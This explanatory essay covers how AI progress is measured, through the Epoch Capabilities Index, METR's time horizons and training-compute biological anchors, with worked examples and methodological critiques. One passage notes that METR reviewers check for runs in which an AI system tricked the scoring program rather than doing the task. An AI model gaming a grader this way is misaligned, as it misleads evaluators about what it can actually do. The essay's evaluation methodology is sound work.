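| System | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 12% | 31% |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| Z | Not tested | 62% | 62% |

Z has a lower average than Y, although Z did better on the only benchmark that both took. To apply the equation, we can use the easy benchmark as a reference, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. X scored 50% on it, so X's capability is also 0. Y scored 88%, which corresponds to log-odds of 2, so Y's capability is 2.

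The scores of these two systems then determine the hard benchmark's difficulty and slope. Y scored 50% on it, so its difficulty equals Y's capability, which is 2. X's capability is 2 below that difficulty, and its score of 12% corresponds to log-odds of −2, so the slope is 1. Z scored 62%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.5, so its capability is 0.5 above the difficulty, at 2.5. The table has no score for Z on the easy benchmark, but the equation implies that it would probably have been 92%.

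Z's estimated capability depends on other systems' results as well as its own. If X had scored 27% on the hard benchmark instead of 12%, the slope would have been 0.5 and Z's capability 3. In the real index too, a system's score can shift slightly when Epoch adds new data about other systems. If neither X nor Y had taken the hard benchmark, nothing would have connected the two tests. Z's 62% would then fit a very capable Z on a very hard benchmark just as well as a weak Z on an easy one.

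Here five scores determine five unknowns exactly. Real scores conflict, and the best fit is a compromise among them.

The zero and unit of the capability scale are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. These systems scored 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one of its units is worth about 24 ECI points. Since the zero is arbitrary, the 20-point gap between the two systems doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

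### What the index has found

A single number summarises the scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues measured how closely the equation matches the actual scores using R², the share of the variation in scores that the equation accounts for. R² averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Systems that do well on one benchmark therefore tend to do well on others. However, Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to these same scores, so the R² values are weaker evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

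The exceptions varied by developer. Anthropic's Claude systems did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini systems tended to do the reverse. The paper cites Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two dimensions explained most of the variation. One was roughly general capability, and the other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics. Epoch now also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A system that scores 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a system with a general score of 160.

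Forecasters mostly use the index to follow the frontier, meaning the systems that had the highest score when they came out. These are some of them, from data that Epoch AI collected on September 1, 2026:

| System | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
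| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI fitted one line to frontier reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to earlier frontier models. The reasoning frontier rose by 14 points a year and the earlier frontier by 6. These rates depend somewhat on the data and on where the analyst divides them. An earlier Epoch analysis used data going back to December 2021 and divided them at April 2024. It found a rise of about 8 points a year before that date and 15 after it.

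If the newer line continues, the frontier will be at about 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for a new frontier system. Progress has since been faster. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, when the line was at about 168. At 14 points a year, that is about five months ahead of the trend. The score is at the top of the 90% interval for that date, so it is surprising but not decisive. Some of the gap may come from a change Epoch made during 2026 to how it calculates scores, described below.

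On the index, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people were less impressed by it. This puzzled Ho and colleagues, who suggest two explanations. Users saw several notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including GPT-4o and o3, so they experienced the change in smaller steps. The estimates for the oldest systems also rest on few scores and may be badly wrong.

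A rough check supports the explanation about sparse data. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 24 points apart in the September data. If the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were half as large, GPT-3 would score about 114. But a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, three years newer than GPT-3, scores only 113. GPT-3's true score was probably lower than the paper estimated, which would make the step to GPT-4 larger. Epoch now starts its standard index in 2023 and warns that estimates for earlier systems are highly uncertain.

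### The Bayesian revision

Epoch calculated the intervals in the September table by bootstrapping. It drew 500 random samples from its data, recalculated the index for each, and recorded how much the results varied. Later in 2026, it replaced bootstrapping with a Bayesian method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty and to be able to compare AI systems directly.

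A Bayesian fit starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and gives more weight to the values that explain the scores better. The starting ranges for capability and difficulty are very wide and favour no value. The fit produces many solutions, called draws, each with a value for every system and benchmark. A system's ECI is the average of its values across the draws, and its 90% interval leaves out the highest and lowest 5% of those values.

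Drawing complete solutions makes systems easier to compare. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1, and their intervals overlapped almost entirely. The intervals don't give the probability that Claude Fable 5 is ahead, but one can estimate it by counting how often Claude Fable 5 has the higher score across many draws.

The new method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is, and it assumes less noise near 0% and 100%. If scores on a benchmark typically vary by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, they vary by 6 points around 90% and by 2 points around 99%. The new method therefore treats results near the ceiling as more precise than the least-squares fit did, which gave an error of one percentage point the same weight at every score.

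Perfect scores create a difficulty because no finite capability gives exactly 100% on the logistic curve. Epoch therefore records any score above 99.9% as 99.9%. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes the resulting problem. With the ARC-AGI slope, a score of 99.9% taken alone implies a capability 11 points higher than a score of 99% does, which is more than nine months of progress at the recent rate. A system's other results will lower the estimate, and Epoch only includes systems with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. But those systems' near-perfect scores still count, and the best systems have more and more of them.

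The intervals describe each system's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which have no uncertainty because they define the scale. This was also true of the older intervals. In September, the interval for GPT-5.1, which is close to GPT-5, was 2.3 points wide. The interval was 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5 and almost 18 for Meta's LLaMA-7B, which is near the bottom of the scale. The widths differ partly because of the systems' distance from the two fixed points and partly because of the quality of the data.

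Both methods assume that the logistic curve is right for every benchmark, so a 90% interval shows how far a score could move only under that assumption.

### Where the equal intervals come from

A link function is the assumed curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success. The index uses the logistic function, so it measures gains in log-odds, and the size of every interval on the scale depends on this assumption.

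The small example shows how much. X, Y and Z had capabilities of 0, 2 and 2.5. If they came out a year apart, progress slowed sharply, from 2 units in one year to half a unit in the next. Now give them capabilities of 0, 1 and 2.5 instead, and let each benchmark have its own curve:

| Capability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (X) | 50% | 12% |
| 1 (Y) | 88% | 50% |
| 2.5 (Z) | Not tested | 62% |

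Both curves rise with capability and reproduce all five scores exactly. But the gains are now 1 and 1.5, so in this version progress sped up. Since both versions fit the scores equally well, the only reason to prefer the original is the requirement that the two benchmarks have S-shaped curves that differ only in position and steepness.

With any number of systems and benchmarks, one can still stretch or squeeze the capability scale in any way that keeps the order, and then bend each benchmark's curve to match. Mokken scaling, a method from psychology, assumes only that greater ability never lowers the chance of success. It can rank test-takers, but the distances between them have no meaning. In Stevens's terms, the scores alone support an ordinal scale, and the shared curve turns it into an interval scale.

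Some benchmarks clearly could not fit the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve. If half of a benchmark's questions are easy and half are extremely hard, scores will rise to 50%, stay there while AI systems improve a great deal, and then rise again. A logistic curve has no flat stretch in the middle. Most benchmarks are less extreme, but their designers don't usually choose questions to produce a particular curve.

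Ho and colleagues also tested a link function with the same straight line for every benchmark between a flat floor and a flat ceiling. It fitted almost as well as the logistic curve (the two R² values were 0.864 and 0.868). This is reassuring because the fit doesn't depend on the exact form of the logistic curve, but it also means the data can't show which curve is right. Both curves are symmetrical and close to straight in the middle, and both versions use one shape for all benchmarks. The test therefore doesn't show what would happen with an asymmetrical curve, or with a different curve for each benchmark.

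More data can sometimes settle such a question. The United States Chess Federation once used a rating formula based on the normal distribution, and later adopted a logistic one because weaker players won more often than the old formula predicted. But chess federations have records of enormous numbers of games, while the ECI covers only a few hundred AI systems, most of which have been tested on fewer than half of the benchmarks.

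In practice, the choice of curve matters more when systems are far apart. Two systems that score between 20% and 80% on several of the same benchmarks are on the nearly straight part of almost any plausible curve, so the choice of curve has little effect on the size of the gap between them relative to other nearby gaps. GPT-3 and GPT-5 have no benchmarks on which both score in that range, so the distance between them is estimated through a chain of comparisons with other systems, and the assumed shape of the curve affects each comparison. This suggests another explanation for the puzzle about the GPT systems, which is that even with perfect data, equal distances on the index might not correspond to what people find equally impressive.

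### Benchmarks built around the systems they test

Benchmark designers aim for questions that the best systems can partly answer, because a test that all current systems fail, or all pass, is of little use. On the paper's scale, the difficulty of new benchmarks has risen along with the capability of AI systems.

The index is meant to handle this, since it estimates difficulty rather than assuming it. Estimating the slope is harder. If AI progress slowed by half while designers produced benchmarks that separated systems twice as finely, scores on each new benchmark would climb as fast as before. The fit can detect the slowdown only if it gives the new benchmarks steeper slopes, and it can estimate those slopes only from systems that have useful scores on both the old and the new benchmarks. There are often few such systems, because the best systems are close to the ceiling of the old benchmark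 by the time a new one appears.

Education researchers have the same problem with vertical scaling, which links tests for different school years to measure how much children learn. Even with thousands of pupils and hundreds of questions, the gap between strong and weak pupils can appear to grow or shrink as children get older, depending on the method.

The newest benchmarks may also test different abilities from the older ones. If an index is based half on coding and half on understanding images, a new system that is 4 units better at coding and no better with images gains 2 units on average. If designers then add hard coding tests until coding makes up three-quarters of the index, the next system to improve by the same amounts gains 3. Progress appears to have sped up by 50% only because the mix of tests changed.

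Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning. The current list has the same bias among the 13 benchmarks that Epoch runs itself. Six of these are mathematics tests, and four of those six are versions or tiers of FrontierMath.

The number of entries matters because the index treats each benchmark as a unit. Standard item response theory uses the result of every question, but those results aren't available for many AI benchmarks, so the researchers used each benchmark's average score. They point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

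Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular tests, which makes the index overestimate some systems. There is some evidence that developers of open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, those systems are further behind the leading closed ones than their scores suggest. Developers may also publish only their better results. Epoch tries to reduce this risk by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are flattering.

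### Reading the index as linear

Epoch nevertheless describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. A rate such as 14 points a year has no meaning by itself, but a change in the rate indicates that progress has sped up or slowed down.

If the logistic curve holds, a gain of 10 points on the index multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever on the scale the gain happens. The factor is about 8 for ARC-AGI and a little over 2 for WeirdML. Equal gains on the index are therefore equal in this one respect, much as equal gains in Elo rating have equal effects on the odds of winning a chess game.

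The analogy with chess is limited because being good at chess is more or less the same as winning games, whereas few people care about benchmark questions for their own sake. Two people who each multiply their odds of answering mathematics exam questions correctly by 8 have not necessarily improved at mathematics by the same amount if they started from different levels. Comparing gains is harder still because the 59 benchmarks have different slopes, so a gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by a different factor on each.

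The scores of frontier AI systems rise steadily over time, even though the fit that produces them uses no dates. This is weaker support for reading progress as linear than it may seem, because the steadiness could come partly from benchmark designers releasing harder tests about as fast as AI systems master the old ones.

The index is most reliable for forecasting over short periods. If a new system scores 3 points above the last one and both have taken many of the same unsaturated benchmarks, it is probably better across a broad range of tasks, and a forecaster can reasonably expect the next few months to look like the last few. A comparison between the rates of progress in 2023 and 2026 depends much more on the assumed curve and the changing set of tests.

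A long forecast also needs a threshold, which the index lacks. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and got a score of 4.4 on the paper's scale, or about 192 ECI points. They described this as roughly two more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but acknowledged that people have only vague intuitions about what a system two such jumps ahead could do. They also translated their scores into time horizons, because task length is easier to picture than a number of points.

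## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues) introduced METR's time horizons in March 2025, and its graph became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called the benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI systems.

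A two-hour horizon means that an AI system succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would. People often misread the name to mean that the system can work alone for two hours. In January 2026 Kwa published a note on the limits of the measure, listed in METR's *Notes*, to correct this and other misinterpretations.

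### From human times to a horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back to minutes. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70.

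*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each task. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, sometimes because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

The AI system then attempts every task six times. A program scores each attempt, and reviewers look for runs in which the system tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time:

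log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, and log₂(t) is the number of doublings from one minute to t, so log₂(64) is 6. The system's ability determines α, and β is how much the system's log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The equation resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, except that METR measures each task's difficulty in advance by timing people.

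Five invented tasks are enough to calculate a horizon. Each takes people four times as long as the one before.

| Task | Human time | Successes in 6 runs | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a setting in a manual | 4 min | 6 | 98% |
| Write a short function | 16 min | 5 | 87% |
| Repair a failing program | 64 min | 3 | 50% |
| Train an image classifier | 256 min | 1 | 13% |
| Build a small database | 1,024 min | 0 | 2% |

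The values that make these results most likely are α = 5.81 and β = 0.97. A 50% chance corresponds to log-odds of 0, so the 50% horizon is the length at which log₂(t) = α/β = 6, or 64 minutes. An 80% chance corresponds to log-odds of 1.39, which gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be large. When METR published its results for GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that the model's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure is more useful to someone who can easily check the work and throw away the failures. METR finds that the two horizons grow at very similar rates, so using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one mostly makes the forecast dates later. For GPT-5 the gap is about two and a half doublings, or nine months if horizons double every 3.6 months.

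Many jobs need much higher reliability than 80%, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. In the invented example, that horizon would be 2.4 minutes, which is shorter than any of the tasks. METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

At its 50% horizon, an AI system tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, a system's attempts at a given task all had the same result, whereas independent attempts would have agreed only about 60% of the time. Retrying a failed task is therefore less likely to succeed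 than it would be if attempts were independent.

### The record up to early 2026

METR found in its 2025 paper that the best systems' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date), but an exponential fitted the record much better than either. METR's equation doesn't use release dates, so the fitting method did not build in the exponential trend.

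METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems.

| AI system | Old tasks (minutes) | New tasks (minutes) | 95% interval on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

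With the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model had not changed. Older systems' horizons fell and newer ones' rose, which made progress look faster. The doubling time for systems released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which is hard to avoid without a strict rule for choosing tasks.

Analysis choices also affect the measured horizons. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated 50% horizons more for recent systems than for earlier ones. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the recent horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes to 293.

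### When an AI system outgrows the tasks

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the month after Time Horizon 1.1. Cotra also reports results on 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

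The invented tasks show why the interval is so wide. Suppose that a better system solves the first four every time, so that only the longest one, at 17 hours, still tests it. Keeping β at 0.97 and fitting α again gives these horizons:

| Successes on the 17-hour task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 23 hours |
| 4 of 6 | 34 hours |
| 5 of 6 | 63 hours |
| 6 of 6 | No finite value |

One lucky run can add 29 hours to the estimated horizon of a system that solves nearly every task, because it has few failures to limit how high the estimate can go. The weaker system in the earlier table failed more of the longer tasks, so one more success on the 64-minute task would only have moved its horizon from 64 to 81 minutes. Having few failures is also why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above 12 hours than below it. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours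 on this set of tasks are unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public systems have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That isn't clearly an acceleration, since Time Horizon 1.1 had already estimated doubling times of 4.3 months for systems released since 2023 and 2.9 months for those released since 2024.

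The old and new figures are not fully consistent. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the best systems should have reached nearly 70 hours by November. Perhaps the new tasks are harder for AI systems than old tasks of the same length. Or the true horizon of Opus 4.6 may have been near the bottom of its interval. A horizon of 5.3 hours in February would have grown to 30 hours by November.

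The difference affects how one judges past forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, although it comes from different tasks.

The update also included tasks without a simple right answer. AI systems had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of those evaluations useful. AI systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives both results, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review. AI systems did better on coding and optimisation tasks, where they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.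 They are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, but from a lower level.

Training probably contributes to this contrast. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI system for succeeding and works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. METR can also calculate a horizon most easily for those tasks, so horizons may grow fastest in the kind of work where they are easiest to measure.

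### Hours or doublings

A system with a four-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon.

Treating capability as proportional to the time horizon leads to strange conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's whole horizon, so this one release would count as a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. If progress is counted in doublings instead, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was 1.3 doublings, while the step from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 was more than 6.

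Opus 4.6 is a convenient example for critics because its 50% horizon is so uncertain. At 80% success, the increase in the horizon was only about 40% as large as all previous progress. But with any steady doubling, a single step eventually adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined, as happens when the horizon goes from 10 hours to 20, or from 20 to 40.

Critics suggest that the exponential growth comes from the people METR timed. On their account, the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difficulty of the task:

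human time = 2^(difficulty − ability)

Suppose that a person with an ability of 0 takes 64 minutes to do a task of difficulty 6, 128 minutes for difficulty 7, and 256 minutes for difficulty 8. If the hardest task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts goes from difficulty 6 to 7 to 8 in equal periods, its horizon doubles each period, even though it gains the same amount of ability each time.

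Psychologists have evidence for something like this rule. The times people take on tests are usually lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, and in a common statistical model, greater ability divides the time by a constant factor. Differences in speed can also be far larger than the differences in ability that people perceive. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code, partly, no doubt, because they knew the code.

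Critics argue that a task has no single length, since a task that takes one programmer two hours takes another who is half as fast four hours. If so, METR's horizons depend on whom it hired. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that an error in all the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow.

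METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this. If so, the hard tasks would look too short relative to the easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

The best argument for measuring capability in hours is that employers pay for hours of work. A day of a programmer's work costs about eight times as much as an hour, so someone who cares about economic value might reasonably say that a system with an eight-hour horizon is eight times as useful as one with a one-hour horizon.

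But a firm can save a day's wages by automating eight one-hour tasks, and the weaker system can already do half of those. A longer horizon is valuable because some work can't be split up. METR therefore counts solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, whereas debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault, can count as a single long task.

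The value of a longer horizon depends on how much of a firm's work consists of long tasks. Suppose a firm spends 10% of its wage bill on tasks of one to two hours, 10% on tasks of two to four hours, and 10% on tasks of four to eight hours. Each doubling of the horizon lets AI do tasks that account for another 10% of the wage bill, so the savings grow steadily while the horizon grows exponentially. For the savings to grow as fast as the horizon, the firm would have to spend twice as much on each band as on the one before.

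So far, there is little sign that usefulness rises in proportion to horizons, even in programming. While horizons grew from about one hour to about five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a loss of about 20% to a gain of about 20%, though the second figure comes with many caveats.

Two people can make the same forecast and still disagree about whether progress is accelerating if one measures it in hours and the other in doublings, as with odds and log-odds. When horizons double at a steady rate, progress accelerates in hours, but it accelerates in doublings only if the doubling time gets shorter.

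### Whether every doubling is an equal step

Counting doublings gives an interval scale only if each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. METR's equation assumes this by using the same β at every task length. Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's 228 tasks by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve.

The curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bent curve also predicted held-back results better than the straight one on all 12 scores the researchers used. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons between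 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the period around GPT-4.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability without converting it to time. Once shifted and rescaled, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons calculated from Nguyen and Fithian's own curve did. They suggest that METR may inadvertently be measuring ability at its set of tasks more than human time. The share of METR's tasks that a system solves is an even simpler measure and gives a similar result, with each extra 6 percentage points corresponding to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

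Although time horizons are expressed in minutes, they resemble the Epoch Capabilities Index in that both begin with a score that has no natural unit. METR then labels its scale in minutes, which makes it easier to understand, but the sizes of the steps still depend on the assumed curve.

The growth of the time horizon could change again as tasks get longer. METR's 228 tasks go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between time and difficulty must stay the same beyond that. If month-long tasks turned out to be barely harder for AI systems than week-long ones, a small gain in ability would multiply the horizon by about four. If they were much harder, the horizon could stall while the systems kept improving.

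In some kinds of work, the time a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI systems, whether the task is short or long. When METR tried its method on questions about videos, it found only a low correlation between how long people took and how often AI systems succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian cite a similar finding by another research group across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even if one can calculate a number of hours for such work, it is a weak measure of an AI system's ability.

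### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's standard tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Most jobs aren't like that, and METR gives this as one reason an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate a day's work. The people it times are also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

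METR has found several signs that AI systems' results depend on how tidy the tasks are. In the original study, AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and in later research their results dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. METR also examined AI-written changes to real software from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

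Newer systems have not closed this gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six AI systems on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's index.

Naam's comparison, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Converting the best system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a time horizon, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times the figure for research work inside OpenAI, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from tasks that were impossible, an objection that Naam also discusses. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers give an AI system are impossible, even a perfect system will succeed only 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon will be almost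 useless as a measure of its ability. METR's standard tasks largely avoid this problem, since people have completed most of them.

METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In the other fields it has studied, horizons also grew roughly exponentially, but from very different starting points.

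## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Benchmark scores and time horizons exist only for AI systems that someone has tested. Forecasters looking decades ahead needed a quantity with a longer record and no ceiling, and for many years they usually chose training compute.

Compute is fairly easy to estimate. Training a network to predict text takes about 6 FLOP per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token of text (a word or part of a word). OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion FLOP, or 3 × 10²³. *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) says compute is probably the easiest input to AI progress to quantify, since the quality of data and algorithms is much harder to measure.

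Forecasters can easily estimate how much compute a company can buy by dividing its budget by the price of computation, and there are long records of both budgets and prices. They can also compare how much computation computers and brains do, which gives them a threshold that doesn't depend on any benchmark.

FLOP counts form a ratio scale, but they measure the computation that goes into training a system, not the capability that results. Twice the compute doesn't make a system twice as capable, and two systems trained with the same compute but different methods or data may differ greatly in capability.

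Even the trend in compute is uncertain. In 2018, OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. *Transformative AI and Compute* repeated the analysis with data up to mid-2021 and found a doubling time of 6.2 months. Our World in Data now puts growth since 2010 at about 4.3-fold a year, or a doubling every 5.7 months. Extending OpenAI's trend from 2018 to 2026 gives over 2,000 times as much growth as the newest figure implies. About half of the notable systems in the data have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones.

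### From the speed of a brain to the cost of training

In the late 1990s, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina does something similar for about a million points, ten times a second, which would take a computer a billion instructions a second. Since the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, Moravec concluded that matching the brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

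Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compared several ways of estimating this. One starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Each passes on a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, and imitating each signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP, so multiplying the three gives 10¹³ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Carlsmith thought that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed.

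These figures describe a brain at work. A computer that runs as fast as a brain still needs the right program, and AI developers now get the program by training. The simplest way to estimate the cost of that training is to treat a person's life up to maturity as one long training run:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) by adulthood, based on 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), but doubts that this is the right comparison for AI training. DeepMind's AlphaStar had already used about a tenth as much compute, and it could only play the video game StarCraft. AI systems have since used far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Our World in Data estimates 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which is 940 times Cotra's figure for a human.

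The sum is too low, probably in part because it leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped how a newborn's brain learns. Engineers also tend to build less efficient things than nature does. Cotra therefore raised the estimate to 10²⁷ FLOP, and then to 10²⁸ after giving less weight to amounts of compute so low that, if they were enough, AI systems should already have succeeded.

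### Six biological anchors

Cotra combined the lifetime estimate with five others. Each uses a biological quantity to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

| Anchor | Where the estimate comes from | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
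| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, about 30 seconds per training example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, about a year per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

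The weights are Cotra's judgments of how likely each anchor is to be right. They add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. The three anchors that use a brain-sized network together have most of the weight.

For these three and the genome anchor, Cotra used the same formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

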